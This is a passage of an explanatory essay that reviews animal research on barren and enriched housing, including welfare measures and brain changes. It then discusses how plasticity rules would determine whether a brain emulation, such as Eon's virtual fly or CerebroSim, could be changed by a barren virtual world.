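Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*, combined 71 studies of 22 species, from bees to monkeys. Some compared enriched with ordinary conditions, and more compared ordinary with stressful ones. To put the results on one scale, the researchers calculated a standardised difference:

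g = (average of the better-treated group − average of the worse-treated group) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

Animals in better conditions were more optimistic than those in worse conditions, with an average g, which includes a small correction for sample size, of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.37). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen animal from the better conditions would be more optimistic than one from the worse conditions about 56% of the time. The test can therefore help to compare groups but is almost useless for judging one animal's mood.

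The results also varied greatly between studies. The average effect was 0.37 in males but 0.10 in females. Only about a quarter of the measurements came from trials described as blinded, meaning the testers did not know which treatment each animal had received.

Drug experiments help check whether the test measures mood. Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, found that drugs that alter mood also alter these judgements, although antidepressants that act on the adrenergic system made animals more pessimistic. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* proposes an explanation that could account for the judgements without involving mood, based on how animals respond across the whole range of signals. The test probably detects mood, but not very precisely.

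### Bored mink

People often call caged animals bored, depressed or apathetic without saying how to tell these states apart. In *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, Meagher and Mason (2012) derived a different prediction from each. An apathetic animal should take little interest in anything. An animal that has lost the capacity for pleasure, a common symptom of depression, should take less interest in rewards. A bored animal should take more interest in everything, even things it would normally avoid.

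The experiment used 29 mink that had spent about seven months in one of two kinds of housing. Sixteen lived in plain wire cages with a nest box. The other 13 had the same cages but could also go through an overhead tunnel to a larger cage with running water, shelves and objects to manipulate. Keepers added something new to the larger cage every month.

Meagher and Mason presented each mink with a series of stimuli for five minutes at a time. Some were unpleasant, such as puffs of air and the glove people used to handle the mink. Others, including a scented candle and a maraca, had no obvious meaning for a mink. The rewarding ones included a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase.

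The mink from plain cages approached all three kinds of stimulus sooner. They also spent more time in contact with the stimuli overall, but when Meagher and Mason compared each kind separately, the difference was clear only for ambiguous stimuli. The mink from plain cages also ate more treats, but that result did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers used to account for multiple tests. The two groups showed similar signs of fear, so the mink from plain cages were not simply bolder or more frightened.

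This pattern fits boredom much better than apathy or depression. But the enriched mink had seen new objects every month, so a maraca may have been less novel to them. The test also measures how much an animal wants stimulation, not how unpleasant it finds going without. Meagher and Mason inferred the unpleasantness from people, who describe monotony as aversive and seek new experiences to escape it.

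### Disease and death

Long-term stress makes people more vulnerable to several diseases, so if conventional cages are stressful, animals living in them should become sicker and die sooner than animals in better cages. Cait and colleagues tested this by combining 214 studies of 6,495 rats and mice. They excluded studies in which only the conventionally housed animals lived alone, so isolation can't explain their results, though it might explain part of the Berkeley results.

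The table gives the standardised difference between the groups, calculated so that a positive number means worse disease in conventional cages.

| Condition | Studies | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 72 | 0.71 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 10 | 0.72 |
| Stroke | 56 | 0.87 |
| Signs of anxiety | 28 | 0.91 |
| Signs of depression | 26 | 1.24 |

Experimenters induced these conditions, for example by injecting tumour cells, so the figures measure how severe a disease became, not how often it arose naturally. The deaths are stronger evidence, since many of those animals had no induced disease. Across 38 studies, the risk of dying at any given time was 48% higher in conventional cages. In the 15 studies with enough deaths to calculate median survival, it was about 9% shorter in those cages.

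Some of the underlying studies were poor. Only 35% of the studies reported that the people assessing the animals did not know how they had been housed, and many treated animals from the same cage as independent cases. Small studies with very large effects were also over-represented among the disease results. But the overall difference remained substantial when Cait and colleagues corrected for these problems, and the results on death rates showed no sign of selective publication.

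Cait and colleagues concluded that conventional cages cause distress, which is a stronger claim than that they harm health. In 78 of the 160 disease studies that they classified by cage contents, the only relevant addition was a running wheel, and exercise can protect the heart without making an animal happier. Cold is another possible explanation for poorer health. *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories* describes mice in ventilated cages without shelters whose tissues showed signs of chronic cold stress. However, Cait and colleagues found no detectable difference in benefit between types of resource. According to AWI's *More Enrichment Makes for Healthier Rodents*, a 2024 follow-up found that health kept improving as researchers added up to five types of resource, including shelters, nesting material and space. Exercise alone therefore probably doesn't explain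 the whole effect.

Either way, a shorter life with worse disease is bad for the animal. The analysis provides much less evidence on whether brain structure reflects that harm. Cait and colleagues counted a small hippocampus as a sign of depression, but only three studies had measured hippocampal volume. It was lower in animals kept in conventional cages, but not significantly.

### Pacing, gnawing and the basal ganglia

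Many caged animals repeat the same movement for no apparent purpose. Mink pace, and mice gnaw the bars or turn somersaults. Such stereotypic behaviour is common in barren housing. *Rattling the cage* (Gygax, Fortes and Voelkl, 2024) reports more of it in mice in conventional laboratory cages than in mice in pet cages with deep bedding and a running disc.

Stereotypic behaviour probably involves the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select, start and stop actions. In 2002 Joseph Garner and Georgia Mason found that the caged bank voles with the most stereotypic behaviour were slow to give up a response that no longer earned food, which suggests they had a general difficulty stopping actions. A year later, Mark Lewis's laboratory reduced repetitive jumping in deer mice by injecting drugs into the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia. The drugs blocked dopamine or glutamate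 receptors, so the result was evidence that activity in the circuit helps cause the behaviour.

Housing can alter the same circuit. Domínguez-Oliva and colleagues describe mice that had 18% less binding to the dopamine transporter, the protein that clears dopamine from synapses, in the striatum after two months in enriched cages. Lewis's laboratory compared dendritic spines in deer mice from enriched and standard cages. Enriched mice had denser spines in the striatum and motor cortex, but only if they had developed little stereotypic behaviour, such as repetitive jumping. This is one of the closest known links between housing, brain structure and a sign of poor welfare, though it doesn't show whether the extra spines prevented the jumping or resulted from the mice doing other things.

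Stereotypic behaviour is also an awkward measure of welfare. It is more common in bad housing, but the animals that pace may not be the worst off. In Meagher and Mason's experiment, the mink that paced most tended to show less interest in some of the stimuli, so pacing was not associated with greater boredom. The correlations were weak, but one possible explanation is that pacing gives an animal some of the stimulation its cage lacks. In 2016 Fureix and colleagues proposed that stereotypic behaviour is an alternative to depression-like inactivity for mice in standard cages.

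### When brain and welfare measures disagree

Some results are consistent with stress hormones linking housing, feelings and the brain. Domínguez-Oliva and colleagues describe an experiment in which experimenters restrained rats for 20 minutes. Corticosterone rose by about 150% in enriched rats and 250% in control rats. But the control rats lived alone, so company may explain the difference.

In other experiments, enrichment did not reduce stress hormones. Moncek, Jezova and colleagues found in 2004 that enriched rats had larger adrenal glands and more corticosterone at rest than rats in standard cages, which researchers would usually take as signs of chronic stress. Conversely, Barker, Bobrovskaya and Howarth (2017), in *Female rats display fewer optimistic responses in a judgment bias test*, found that female rats in metabolic cages, a restrictive type of research housing, became less optimistic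 without a physiological stress response. Such mismatches between hormones and mood probably arise because physiological measures mostly reflect how intense an emotion is, not whether it is pleasant, according to *Judgment Bias Responses in Domestic Dog Puppies at 60 Days of Age*. A rat may have high corticosterone both when exploring a tunnel and when fleeing an enemy.

Enriched housing can also make life worse for some animals. Male mice may fight over a shelter or other object worth guarding, which could give a subordinate male more to fear even though he has more to explore. Cait and colleagues wanted to check whether this had happened in the studies they combined, but none of the studies that used groups of male mice had reported on it.

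The cortex can grow without any obvious improvement in welfare, as it did in the Berkeley rats that lived alone and were put in a maze each day. This growth doesn't depend on lower stress hormones, since the cortex still grew in enriched rats without a pituitary gland. Conversely, the mice that Grégoire and colleagues moved in and out of a complex cage had less corticosterone but no increase in new neurons.

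More dendrite growth doesn't always mean better welfare, either. In 2002 Sumantra Chattarji's laboratory in Bangalore repeatedly immobilised rats, which severely stresses them. Their dendrites shrank in part of the hippocampus but grew in part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear.

### Cause, symptom or companion?

A brain change could cause poor welfare, for instance by making an animal more fearful or less able to cope. It could be a symptom of poor welfare, as when stress shrinks dendrites in the hippocampus. Or the two could be separate effects of the same bare cage, if it gives a rat too little to learn and also bores it.

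The third explanation best fits the weight and thickness of the cortex, because both seem to depend more on learning and exploring than on stress. Some hippocampal changes are more likely to be symptoms. Changes in the basal ganglia are the best candidates for a cause, but they help to cause repetitive behaviour, and no one has shown that the repetition itself makes the animal feel worse.

Barren housing is very probably bad for rodents and mink. The main evidence is how hard they will work to escape it, how they respond to stimulation, and their health. Measurements of brain changes add little to this case.

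## What must an emulation contain for its environment to change its brain?

A bare cage alters a rat's brain because living neurons keep adjusting their connections. The connections in a brain model change only if its builders include rules for changing them, and the best-known brain model of 2026, a virtual fruit fly, has almost no such rules.

### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems, a company that wants to build brain emulations, released a video of its fly in March 2026. The fly follows invisible taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to groom itself when virtual dust builds up, then walks on and eats.

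Its brain is mainly a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections taken from the map of an adult fly's brain. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, with a single number for its voltage. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and between signals it drifts back towards a resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the unit fires and resets. Modellers call this a point neuron because it has no branches or shape.

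According to Mineault, Shiu's group gave every neuron the same settings. The group set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses in the map by a constant, which they found by trial and error and used for the whole brain.

The body is a separate simulation with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Eon Systems says that events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The system then calculates the brain's response and converts the activity of certain neurons into commands that move the body, which changes what the fly senses next. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, which the company says may be too slow for some behaviours.

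This exchange carries very little information. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands down from a fly's brain, and Eon uses only a few of them, for functions such as turning, walking forward and feeding. Other programs, which had already learned to imitate walking flies, then work out how to move the legs. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects movement. The model also calculates activity in the visual system, but the company calls this somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects the fly's behavior.

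Eon says that "internal state, plasticity, learning, hormonal changes are largely missing" from its virtual fly. A living fly reacts to sugar differently depending on whether it is hungry and what it has learned. The virtual fly's connections are fixed, so it learns nothing from finding the banana.

### The dispute over "uploading"

Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Neuroscientists objected, and some accused the company of misrepresenting its work. Critics argued that an uploaded fly should be able to do whatever the original could, including in new situations. Eon's fly selects from a few behaviours already programmed into its simulated body. A short script with rules such as "if dusty, groom" could have produced much the same video.

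The critics seem right about the word "upload." Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels, but if a simplified model built from a connectome is a partial upload, then Shiu's model was one before Eon gave it a body, and so were many others. Eon was more modest in its technical post than in the announcement, warning that the results do not prove that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

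The critics mostly asked whether the model behaves like a fly, which is a separate question from whether its surroundings could change it. A better copy of the wiring would not settle the second question.

### The male fly connectome

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus and other collaborators. It was the largest brain map to date, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. A brain model that included the cord could in principle move a virtual body through the fly's own motor wiring.

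Hobbyists soon posted videos in which the connectome appeared to play Doom, Minecraft, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber player said it had overtrained on one track and could not generalise to others. It also made little use of its visual input. Other projects added a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or ran backpropagation, the standard training method for artificial neural networks, through the connectome itself.

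In these projects, an outside algorithm changes the model to improve its performance on a task, and that algorithm does not come from measurements of flies. Improvement with training therefore does not show that the model has a fly's plasticity. If such a model changed in a dull virtual room, we would learn something about the algorithm but very little about flies.

Mineault also points out that fly brains vary little between individuals, and that their wiring provides much of what learning provides in the mammalian cortex. A static model of a fly brain therefore probably leaves out less than a static model of a rat brain would.

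### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Realistic movement is weak evidence that a model brain works like the original. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how Tuthill and three colleagues connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly body. The fly body supplied the sensory input, and an artificial neural network learned by trial and error to turn the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs.

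The combination walked very much like a real fly. The team called it "biologically meaningless" because it reveals nothing about either animal, and warned that a model can copy an animal's behaviour without copying its biology. The journal's reviewers found the evidence for this solid but asked for more analysis and a clearer account of the methods.

An enrichment experiment on a virtual animal could be misleading in the same way. Suppose an animal with a trained interface of this kind walked less after a simulated month in an empty arena. If the interface had kept learning during that month, the change might be in the interface rather than the brain model. Experimenters would have to inspect the model's connections to find out, just as the Berkeley anatomists had to look inside the rats' brains.

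### Mouse and human models

A rodent model would be more useful here than a fly model, because nearly all the evidence on enrichment comes from rats and mice. RIKEN's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, run on the Fugaku supercomputer, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. That is a little under 3,000 synapses per neuron, fewer than the 4,000 or more per neuron in the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex.

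The neurons in the simulation shown in Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* are much more detailed than Eon's. Each is made of many compartments, short sections of the cell with their own voltage. But the run shown has the cortex in a resting state, so it doesn't test how surroundings affect the cortex.

The wiring of rodent models is also partly guesswork. Schons' *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* explains that the largest piece of rodent brain imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, so modellers must make assumptions about the rest. When he wrote the guide in October 2025, no brain model controlled a simulated rodent body, so housing experiments could not yet be run on an emulated rodent. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that recent advances could make it possible to map a full mouse brain in about five years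 for $100 million.

The largest models are the least like copies of a particular brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in a human brain, on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Its wiring was derived from MRI, which cannot show single synapses, so the individual connections are not those of any real person.

One of CerebroSim's methods for saving memory would be hard to combine with plasticity. Instead of storing every synapse, the program can regenerate each one from the same recipe whenever a signal arrives. This works as long as the synapse never changes. If experience altered it, the program would have to store the change, and with 100 trillion synapses that could take up much of the memory saved.

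Speed is another obstacle. Schons reports that an earlier human-scale model ran 120 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors. At that speed, simulating the Berkeley group's 30 days of housing would take almost ten years.

In *How far are we from human brain simulation*, written for the Allen Institute, Muir (2026) says that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years. But a model that reproduces how a brain works on the day of the scan may not reproduce how that brain would have changed by the following month.

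### Four levels of plasticity

Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on seven biological features, including plasticity. The table lists their four levels of plasticity and how long each kind of change usually lasts.

| Level | What can change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing in the wiring or synapses | – |
| Limited | A synapse's strength after recent use | Milliseconds to seconds |
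| More extensive | The strength of existing synapses, for example by spike timing | Hours or days, sometimes longer |
| Full | Which neurons connect, through growth and pruning | Potentially months or years |

In one common model at the second level, the sending side of a synapse has a limited pool of resources. Each signal uses a fraction U of what is left, and the pool then refills. If U is one half, the second of two signals in quick succession is half as strong as the first. After a few seconds of rest, the pool is full again and no trace of the activity remains. A virtual room could therefore affect such a model's activity from moment to moment, but could not cause lasting changes in its synapses.

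Enrichment took about four days to change the rat cortex measurably, so a model needs at least the third level to show anything comparable, and the fourth to gain or lose connections.

Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates of the computing power needed for brain emulation stop at the second level. They point out that the models they considered lack long-term plasticity and so could not form new memories. An emulation with long-term plasticity would need more computing power than they estimated, but nobody can say how much more without knowing which plasticity rules it would use.

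### Does an emulation have to be plastic?

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report, does not include plasticity among its requirements for a "minimal brain emulation" (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Such an emulation must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses and distinguish types of cell. It can use point neurons, as long as it runs at the timescale on which neurons fire.

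In the report's table of levels, the label "minimal brain emulation" probably doesn't describe the whole row beside it, since according to the caption, bold type marks the minimum. The label can make growth and pruning seem part of the minimum because they are in that row, but the row also includes the whole body and timing in microseconds, which is far more than the website's list requires.

Schons, who led the report, uses a stricter standard in his guide. His definition of a "biologically faithful" emulation requires complete growth and pruning of connections, along with non-neural cells, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. He considers no existing brain model fully biologically accurate.

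A static model could therefore meet the minimal standard, but builders may still want plasticity for practical reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a generic virtual body might be good enough for an emulation if the brain model can adapt to it, and that adaptation would probably require plastic connections. The same plasticity would make the brain model sensitive to the rest of its surroundings.

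### Rules for strengthening synapses

A connectome records which neurons were connected when the animal died, but not the rules by which those connections would have changed. Zanichelli and colleagues think these rules may be as important as the connectome. The rules are hard to measure because the changes develop over hours or days in living tissue. Modellers mostly rely on rules that experimenters worked out from small numbers of cells.

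The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo made pairs of cultured rat neurons fire at slightly different times. When the sending neuron fired just before the receiving one, the synapse between them grew stronger. When it fired just after, the synapse grew weaker. Modellers usually write this as

Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

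where Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, and Δt is the time at which the receiving neuron fired minus the time at which the sending neuron fired. A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible increase and decrease. τ₊ and τ₋, typically around 20 milliseconds, set how quickly the effect fades as the two spikes move apart. If A₊ is 1% and τ₊ is 20 milliseconds, a sending neuron that fires 10 milliseconds early strengthens the synapse by 0.61%. One that fires 40 milliseconds early strengthens it by only 0.14%.

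Real synapses also respond to how often neurons fire and to bursts of spikes, which this simple version does not capture. More advanced rules account for several spikes at a time or calculate the flow of calcium into the cell.

Spike timing can also make a network unstable. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire just after the sending one, which strengthens the synapse again. Models therefore need something to stop runaway growth, and living neurons seem to have it. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano's laboratory silenced cultured rat neurons for two days and found that their synapses had grown stronger. When the experimenters made neurons overactive instead, their synapses weakened. This is synaptic scaling, a form of homeostatic plasticity, and a simple version of the rule is

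Δwᵢ = k · wᵢ · (r₀ − r)

where wᵢ is the strength of one of the neuron's incoming synapses, r is its average firing rate, r₀ is its target rate, and k sets the speed of the correction. Suppose the target is five spikes per second, the neuron manages only four, and k is 0.01. Every incoming synapse then grows by 1%. A synapse that was twice as strong as its neighbour still is, so scaling can correct the neuron's overall activity without erasing the differences that learning has produced.

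### A rule for growing connections

Neither of these rules can create a synapse between neurons that have none. In 2013 Markus Butz and Arjen van Ooyen proposed a rule that can. In their model, each neuron has a number of sites, z, where a synapse could form. Some are spines, and others are boutons, the swellings on an axon that send signals. The number of sites changes with the neuron's own average activity, C, which the model tracks as a calcium level:

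dz/dt = ν · [2 · e^(−((C − m)/s)²) − 1]

Here dz/dt is the rate at which the neuron gains or loses sites, and ν is the fastest possible growth rate. The neuron has a target level of activity and a lower minimum level that it needs to grow, and m is the midpoint between them. The width s is the difference between the two levels divided by 2√(ln 2), which makes growth zero at both.

If the minimum is 1 and the target is 5, a neuron with activity of 3 adds sites at the full rate. At 1 or 5 it neither gains nor loses any. At 6, or when silent, it loses them at 58% of the full rate. Vacant spines and boutons on different neurons then pair at random to form synapses, more often if the neurons are close together. When a neuron withdraws a site that is in use, the synapse disappears and the partner site becomes vacant again.

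Butz and van Ooyen tested the rule in a model of the visual cortex after part of the retina was damaged. As in real animals, spines turned over fastest in the middle of the area that had lost its input, and new connections from neighbouring areas gradually made up for the loss. NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of point neurons, now includes a version of the rule.

The rule fits the enrichment experiments less well. If enrichment makes a neuron fire above its target, the rule removes spines, but enriched rats often had more of them. Enrichment might also raise the target, but nothing in the rule implies that it would. The rule also depends only on a neuron's activity, so it would have trouble explaining why acrobatic training added synapses in the cerebellum experiment by Black and colleagues but heavy exercise did not.

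Modellers can make change depend on more than activity by adding a chemical signal. In the simplest "three-factor" rules,

Δw = M · e

where e is a temporary tag that the timing of spikes leaves on a synapse, and M is the level of a chemical such as dopamine or norepinephrine. The tag becomes a lasting change only if enough of the chemical arrives before it fades. This could help explain why drugs that interfere with norepinephrine reduced the effects of complex housing on rats' brains. It also means that an emulation might need a model of alertness or reward before its surroundings could affect it in a lifelike way. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, most current brain models leave such chemicals out.

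### Which animal findings could a model reproduce?

Even with all these rules, a network of point neurons could not reproduce most of the changes measured in rodents. It has no tissue, so it has no equivalent of the thicker cortex, the Berkeley group's best-known result. The network could gain connections, but its neurons have no dendrites to lengthen. A model with many compartments, like that of the mouse cortex, does have dendrites, but they stay the same length unless the builders add a rule for growth.

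An emulation could grow new neurons, since a program can add units to a network. James Aimone, Janet Wiles and Fred Gage did this in a 2009 model of the dentate gyrus that kept gaining immature granule cells. An emulation would also need a rule that links the new cells' survival to running or other experience, but the animal evidence isn't yet clear enough to specify one.

Many networks of point neurons, including CerebroSim, already give each connection its own delay, which is a partial equivalent of myelin. If those delays changed with activity, the model could reproduce the effect of thicker or thinner myelin on signal speed without representing the sheath.

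Some of these omissions may not matter. If extra blood vessels only supply energy to active tissue, an emulation that runs on a computer's power supply can do without them. Glia are harder to leave out, because astrocytes affect how synapses work and microglia remove some synapses. The table shows what each finding would require of an emulation.

| Finding in animals | What an emulation would need | Equivalent in a network of point neurons |
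|---|---|---|
| Thicker, heavier cortex | A model of tissue in which cells, vessels and fluid take up space | None |
| Longer dendrites with more branches | Neurons with many compartments and a rule for growing branches | None |
| More spines and synapses per neuron | A structural rule such as Butz and van Ooyen's | The number of connections, but not the shape of spines |
| Changes in existing synapses | Spike-timing and scaling rules, and several types of synapse that renew their proteins | Strength only, in most models |
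| More new neurons in the hippocampus | Rules for the birth, maturing, wiring and death of cells | Possible if the program can add and delete neurons |
| More or larger glia | Models of glial cells and their effects on synapses | None |
| Thicker or thinner myelin | Signal delays that change with activity | The delay, but not the sheath |
| More blood vessels | A model of blood flow and energy supply | None |

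## What would a barren virtual world do to a plastic emulation?

No one has run a plastic emulation of a mammal's brain, so predictions have to be based on the rules that builders might give one. Animal experiments can show whether living neurons follow similar rules. Suppose builders copy an adult rat's brain, give it a virtual body and leave it alone in a plain virtual room for several simulated months. The result would depend on which of four designs they used, ranging from one with fixed connections to one that includes glia and hormones.

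### Fixed connections

A barren virtual world can change only the neural activity of a static emulation, because its synapses would stay as they were on the day of the scan. Its neurons might fire less or in more repetitive patterns, and activity circulating in the network could briefly carry a trace of recent events.

No living brain is static, so no animal experiment matches this design exactly. The closest finding is that hippocampal activity changed quickly when experimenters added objects to a virtual track, a change that needed no new connections. A static emulation could respond the same way. But it would form no lasting memories in either world, so the two worlds could not leave lasting differences in it.

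### Changing strengths only

An emulation whose synapses can strengthen and weaken would probably adapt to whatever the barren room contained. Each neuron in the visual cortex responds best to lines at a particular angle. In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024) fitted adult mice with goggles that let them see lines at only one angle. After four weeks, the neurons' preferred angles had shifted, on average, towards that angle. After three weeks of normal vision, the original mixture of preferences had largely returned.

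The preferred angles also drift in mice with normal vision, by about 0.3 degrees a day. The goggles gave this drift a direction without increasing it. Bauer and colleagues reproduced this in a model where only the strengths of synapses changed, through Hebbian learning and random fluctuations. In the model, normal visual input kept correcting the random changes, while the restricted view steered the preferred angles towards the one still visible. So changes in synaptic strength alone can produce the effect, although real mice also gain and lose spines.

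An emulation of this kind could not gain a connection that was missing from the original map. It could weaken an existing connection to zero, which has the same immediate effect on the network as removing it, as Fauth, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewiring of adult neural networks*. But if the program still stores the weakened connection, later experience may be able to strengthen it again, whereas a removed connection would have to form anew.

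Even with fixed wiring, the effect of losing input depends on the plasticity rule. *Homeostatic Plasticity Achieved by Incorporation of Random Fluctuations and Soft-Bounded Hebbian Plasticity* describes how a cell's synapses responded under four rules when modellers silenced its input neurons. Two rules left every synapse unchanged. A third, which included random fluctuations, shuffled the synapses' strengths and slowly raised their average. The fourth, which included homeostatic scaling, raised the strengths steeply.

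Homeostatic scaling seems to occur in living animals as well as in cultured neurons. In *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade*, Echegoyen, Neu and colleagues (2007) used a drug to block activity in the hippocampus of rats for two days. Afterwards, the cells there responded more strongly to stimulation. An emulation with a similar rule might become more sensitive in a world with very little sensory input.

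### Growth and pruning

If an emulation can also grow and remove connections, it could end up with more or fewer than it started with. An illustrative example shows how. Suppose a neuron gains 100 synapses a day and loses 1% of those it has. If N is the number of synapses, g the daily gain and λ the fraction lost each day,

dN/dt = g − λN

The number stops changing when gains equal losses, at N = g/λ. Here that is 100/0.01 = 10,000.

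Now suppose that disuse in a barren room raises the loss to 1.25% a day. On the first day the neuron loses 125 synapses and gains only 100. As the total falls, so does the number lost each day, until the neuron settles at 100/0.0125 = 8,000. After t days it has

N(t) = 8,000 + 2,000 · e^(−t/80)

The 80 is the time constant in simulated days (1/0.0125), which is how long about 63% of the change takes. After 30 days, the length of many Berkeley experiments, the neuron would still have about 9,375 synapses.

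The starting total is realistic. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* (Runge, Cardoso and de Chevigny, 2020) gives a figure of about 10,000 spines per neuron in the mouse cortex. The turnover is probably too fast for an adult. In one experiment the paper reviews, mice more than four months old lost about 5% of the spines in their whisker area in two weeks, or 0.36% a day. If disuse raised that rate by a quarter, the neuron would still eventually lose a fifth of its synapses, but the time constant would be about 220 days.

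However, disuse sometimes reduces spine loss. In the same experiment, researchers trimmed the whiskers on one side of month-old mice. Over two weeks, the share of spines eliminated fell from 17% to 10%, while the share of new ones hardly changed, from 6% to 5%. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of dendritic spines in the living brain* reports that blocking NMDA receptors had a similar effect, which suggests that pruning at that age depends on activity. In the older mice, trimming changed neither rate.

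Disuse could also raise the gain. Under a homeostatic rule like the one Butz and van Ooyen proposed, a neuron whose activity drops somewhat below its target tends to form more connections. The table shows several possible effects of disuse on the same imaginary neuron.

| Effect of disuse | Daily gain | Daily loss | Synapses at balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| More loss | 100 | 1.25% | 8,000 |
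| Less loss | 100 | 0.8% | 12,500 |
| More growth | 125 | 1% | 12,500 |
| More growth and more loss | 125 | 1.25% | 10,000 |

A barren world could therefore reduce the number of synapses, increase it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rules. If growth and loss both rise by a quarter, the total stays at 10,000, but the neuron replaces 125 synapses a day instead of 100, a change that a synapse count alone would miss. The 12,500 in the "more growth" row is an upper limit, because under a real homeostatic rule the new synapses would raise the neuron's activity and slow its growth.

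### Simulations of lost input

Modellers have tested such rules by removing input from part of a network. In *Homeostatic structural plasticity can account for topology changes following deafferentation*, Butz, Steenbuck and van Ooyen (2014) simulated 400 neurons that all received a steady, noisy external input. After the network had grown its connections, they permanently cut this input to a central block of neurons and followed the rewiring for 24 simulated weeks.

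They repeated the simulation with three settings for how much activity a neuron needed before it could grow spines, which receive signals, or boutons, which send them.

When spines could grow at lower activity than boutons, the network repaired itself, as in Butz and van Ooyen's earlier model of retinal damage. For about six weeks the deprived neurons lost outgoing connections, while neighbours with normal input grew new connections to them. This raised the deprived neurons' activity until they could grow boutons again, and most returned to their target level.

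When spines and boutons could both grow at low activity, the deprived neurons kept almost all their old connections and added many more, largely among themselves. Their activity recovered fastest, but with much less input from the intact neighbours.

When spines needed more activity to grow than boutons did, the deprived neurons never recovered. They couldn't grow enough spines to receive the input their neighbours could have supplied, and they lost many of their outgoing connections.

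The same loss of input therefore led to replacement, overgrowth or decline depending on two numbers, which a connectome would not give builders. The simulations also differ from a barren world because most of the network kept its normal input and could supply the part that lost it. In an empty virtual room, input might fall across many senses at once, leaving fewer neighbours with normal input to make up the loss.

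### Little input or none

A barren room still provides sensory input. An IC rat could see its cage, smell its food, feel the floor and hear itself move. An emulation in a plain virtual room would have similar sensations if its virtual body supplied them. If the builders also disconnected the body, the emulation would have no sensations, which might have the opposite effect to a dull room.

Lu, Diaz-Pier and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between homeostatic synaptic scaling and homeostatic structural plasticity*, found such a reversal in living slices of mouse hippocampus. For three days they applied a drug that blocks AMPA receptors. A low dose weakened the signals between neurons, and spine density rose. A dose 250 times higher blocked the signals almost completely, and spine density fell.

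Lu and colleagues then simulated a network of 12,500 neurons and varied the outside input to 1,000 of them. They used a growth rule in which low activity stimulates growth but near-silence causes loss. With 95% of their usual input, the 1,000 neurons formed more connections and returned to their target activity. With no outside input, they disconnected from the network. Under a different rule, which stopped both growth and loss in silent neurons, severely deprived neurons fell silent but kept their connections.

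Adding homeostatic scaling could reverse the disconnection, but only if the scaling was strong enough. The silent neurons' few remaining synapses then strengthened until the neurons fired again, and their connections grew back. But the recovered neurons fired in unusually close synchrony, which Lu and colleagues compared to the activity in epilepsy after a brain injury. A network can therefore regain its connections and average activity without returning to normal.

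Sensory deprivation experiments also give mixed results. Bengoetxea and colleagues report that animals reared in the dark have fewer synapses per neuron in the visual cortex and do not develop sharp vision. But *Upregulation of excitatory neurons and downregulation of inhibitory neurons in barrel cortex* reports that mice had more spines after losing whisker input, with 9.1 per 10 micrometres of one kind of dendrite compared with 8.1.

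Removing part of an input can also create a new experience. When researchers trim every other whisker, neighbouring patches of cortex receive very different signals. According to *Sensory Experience as a Regulator of Structural Plasticity*, this increases the turnover of spines and stabilises new ones in some neurons. A virtual room with realistic touch but no sound might similarly make some connections grow because of the contrast between touch and hearing.

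Dark rearing is an imperfect guide to what would happen to an emulated adult. It deprives an animal of light while its visual cortex is still developing, but the animal can still hear, smell and touch. Some of the effects also reverse quickly. *Visual Deprivation Decreases Somatic GAD65 Puncta Number on Layer 2/3 Pyramidal Neurons* reports that mice kept in darkness for their first five weeks had fewer inhibitory contacts on certain pyramidal neurons, and that three days of light restored the normal number.

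No animal experiment shows what months without any input would do to a whole brain. Nagaoka, Takehara and colleagues (2016), in *Abnormal intrinsic dynamics of dendritic spines*, note that animals cannot survive if all cortical activity stops, so experimenters can silence only small areas. But in an emulation, a faulty connection between the brain model and its virtual body could cut off every sense.

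### Glia and hormones

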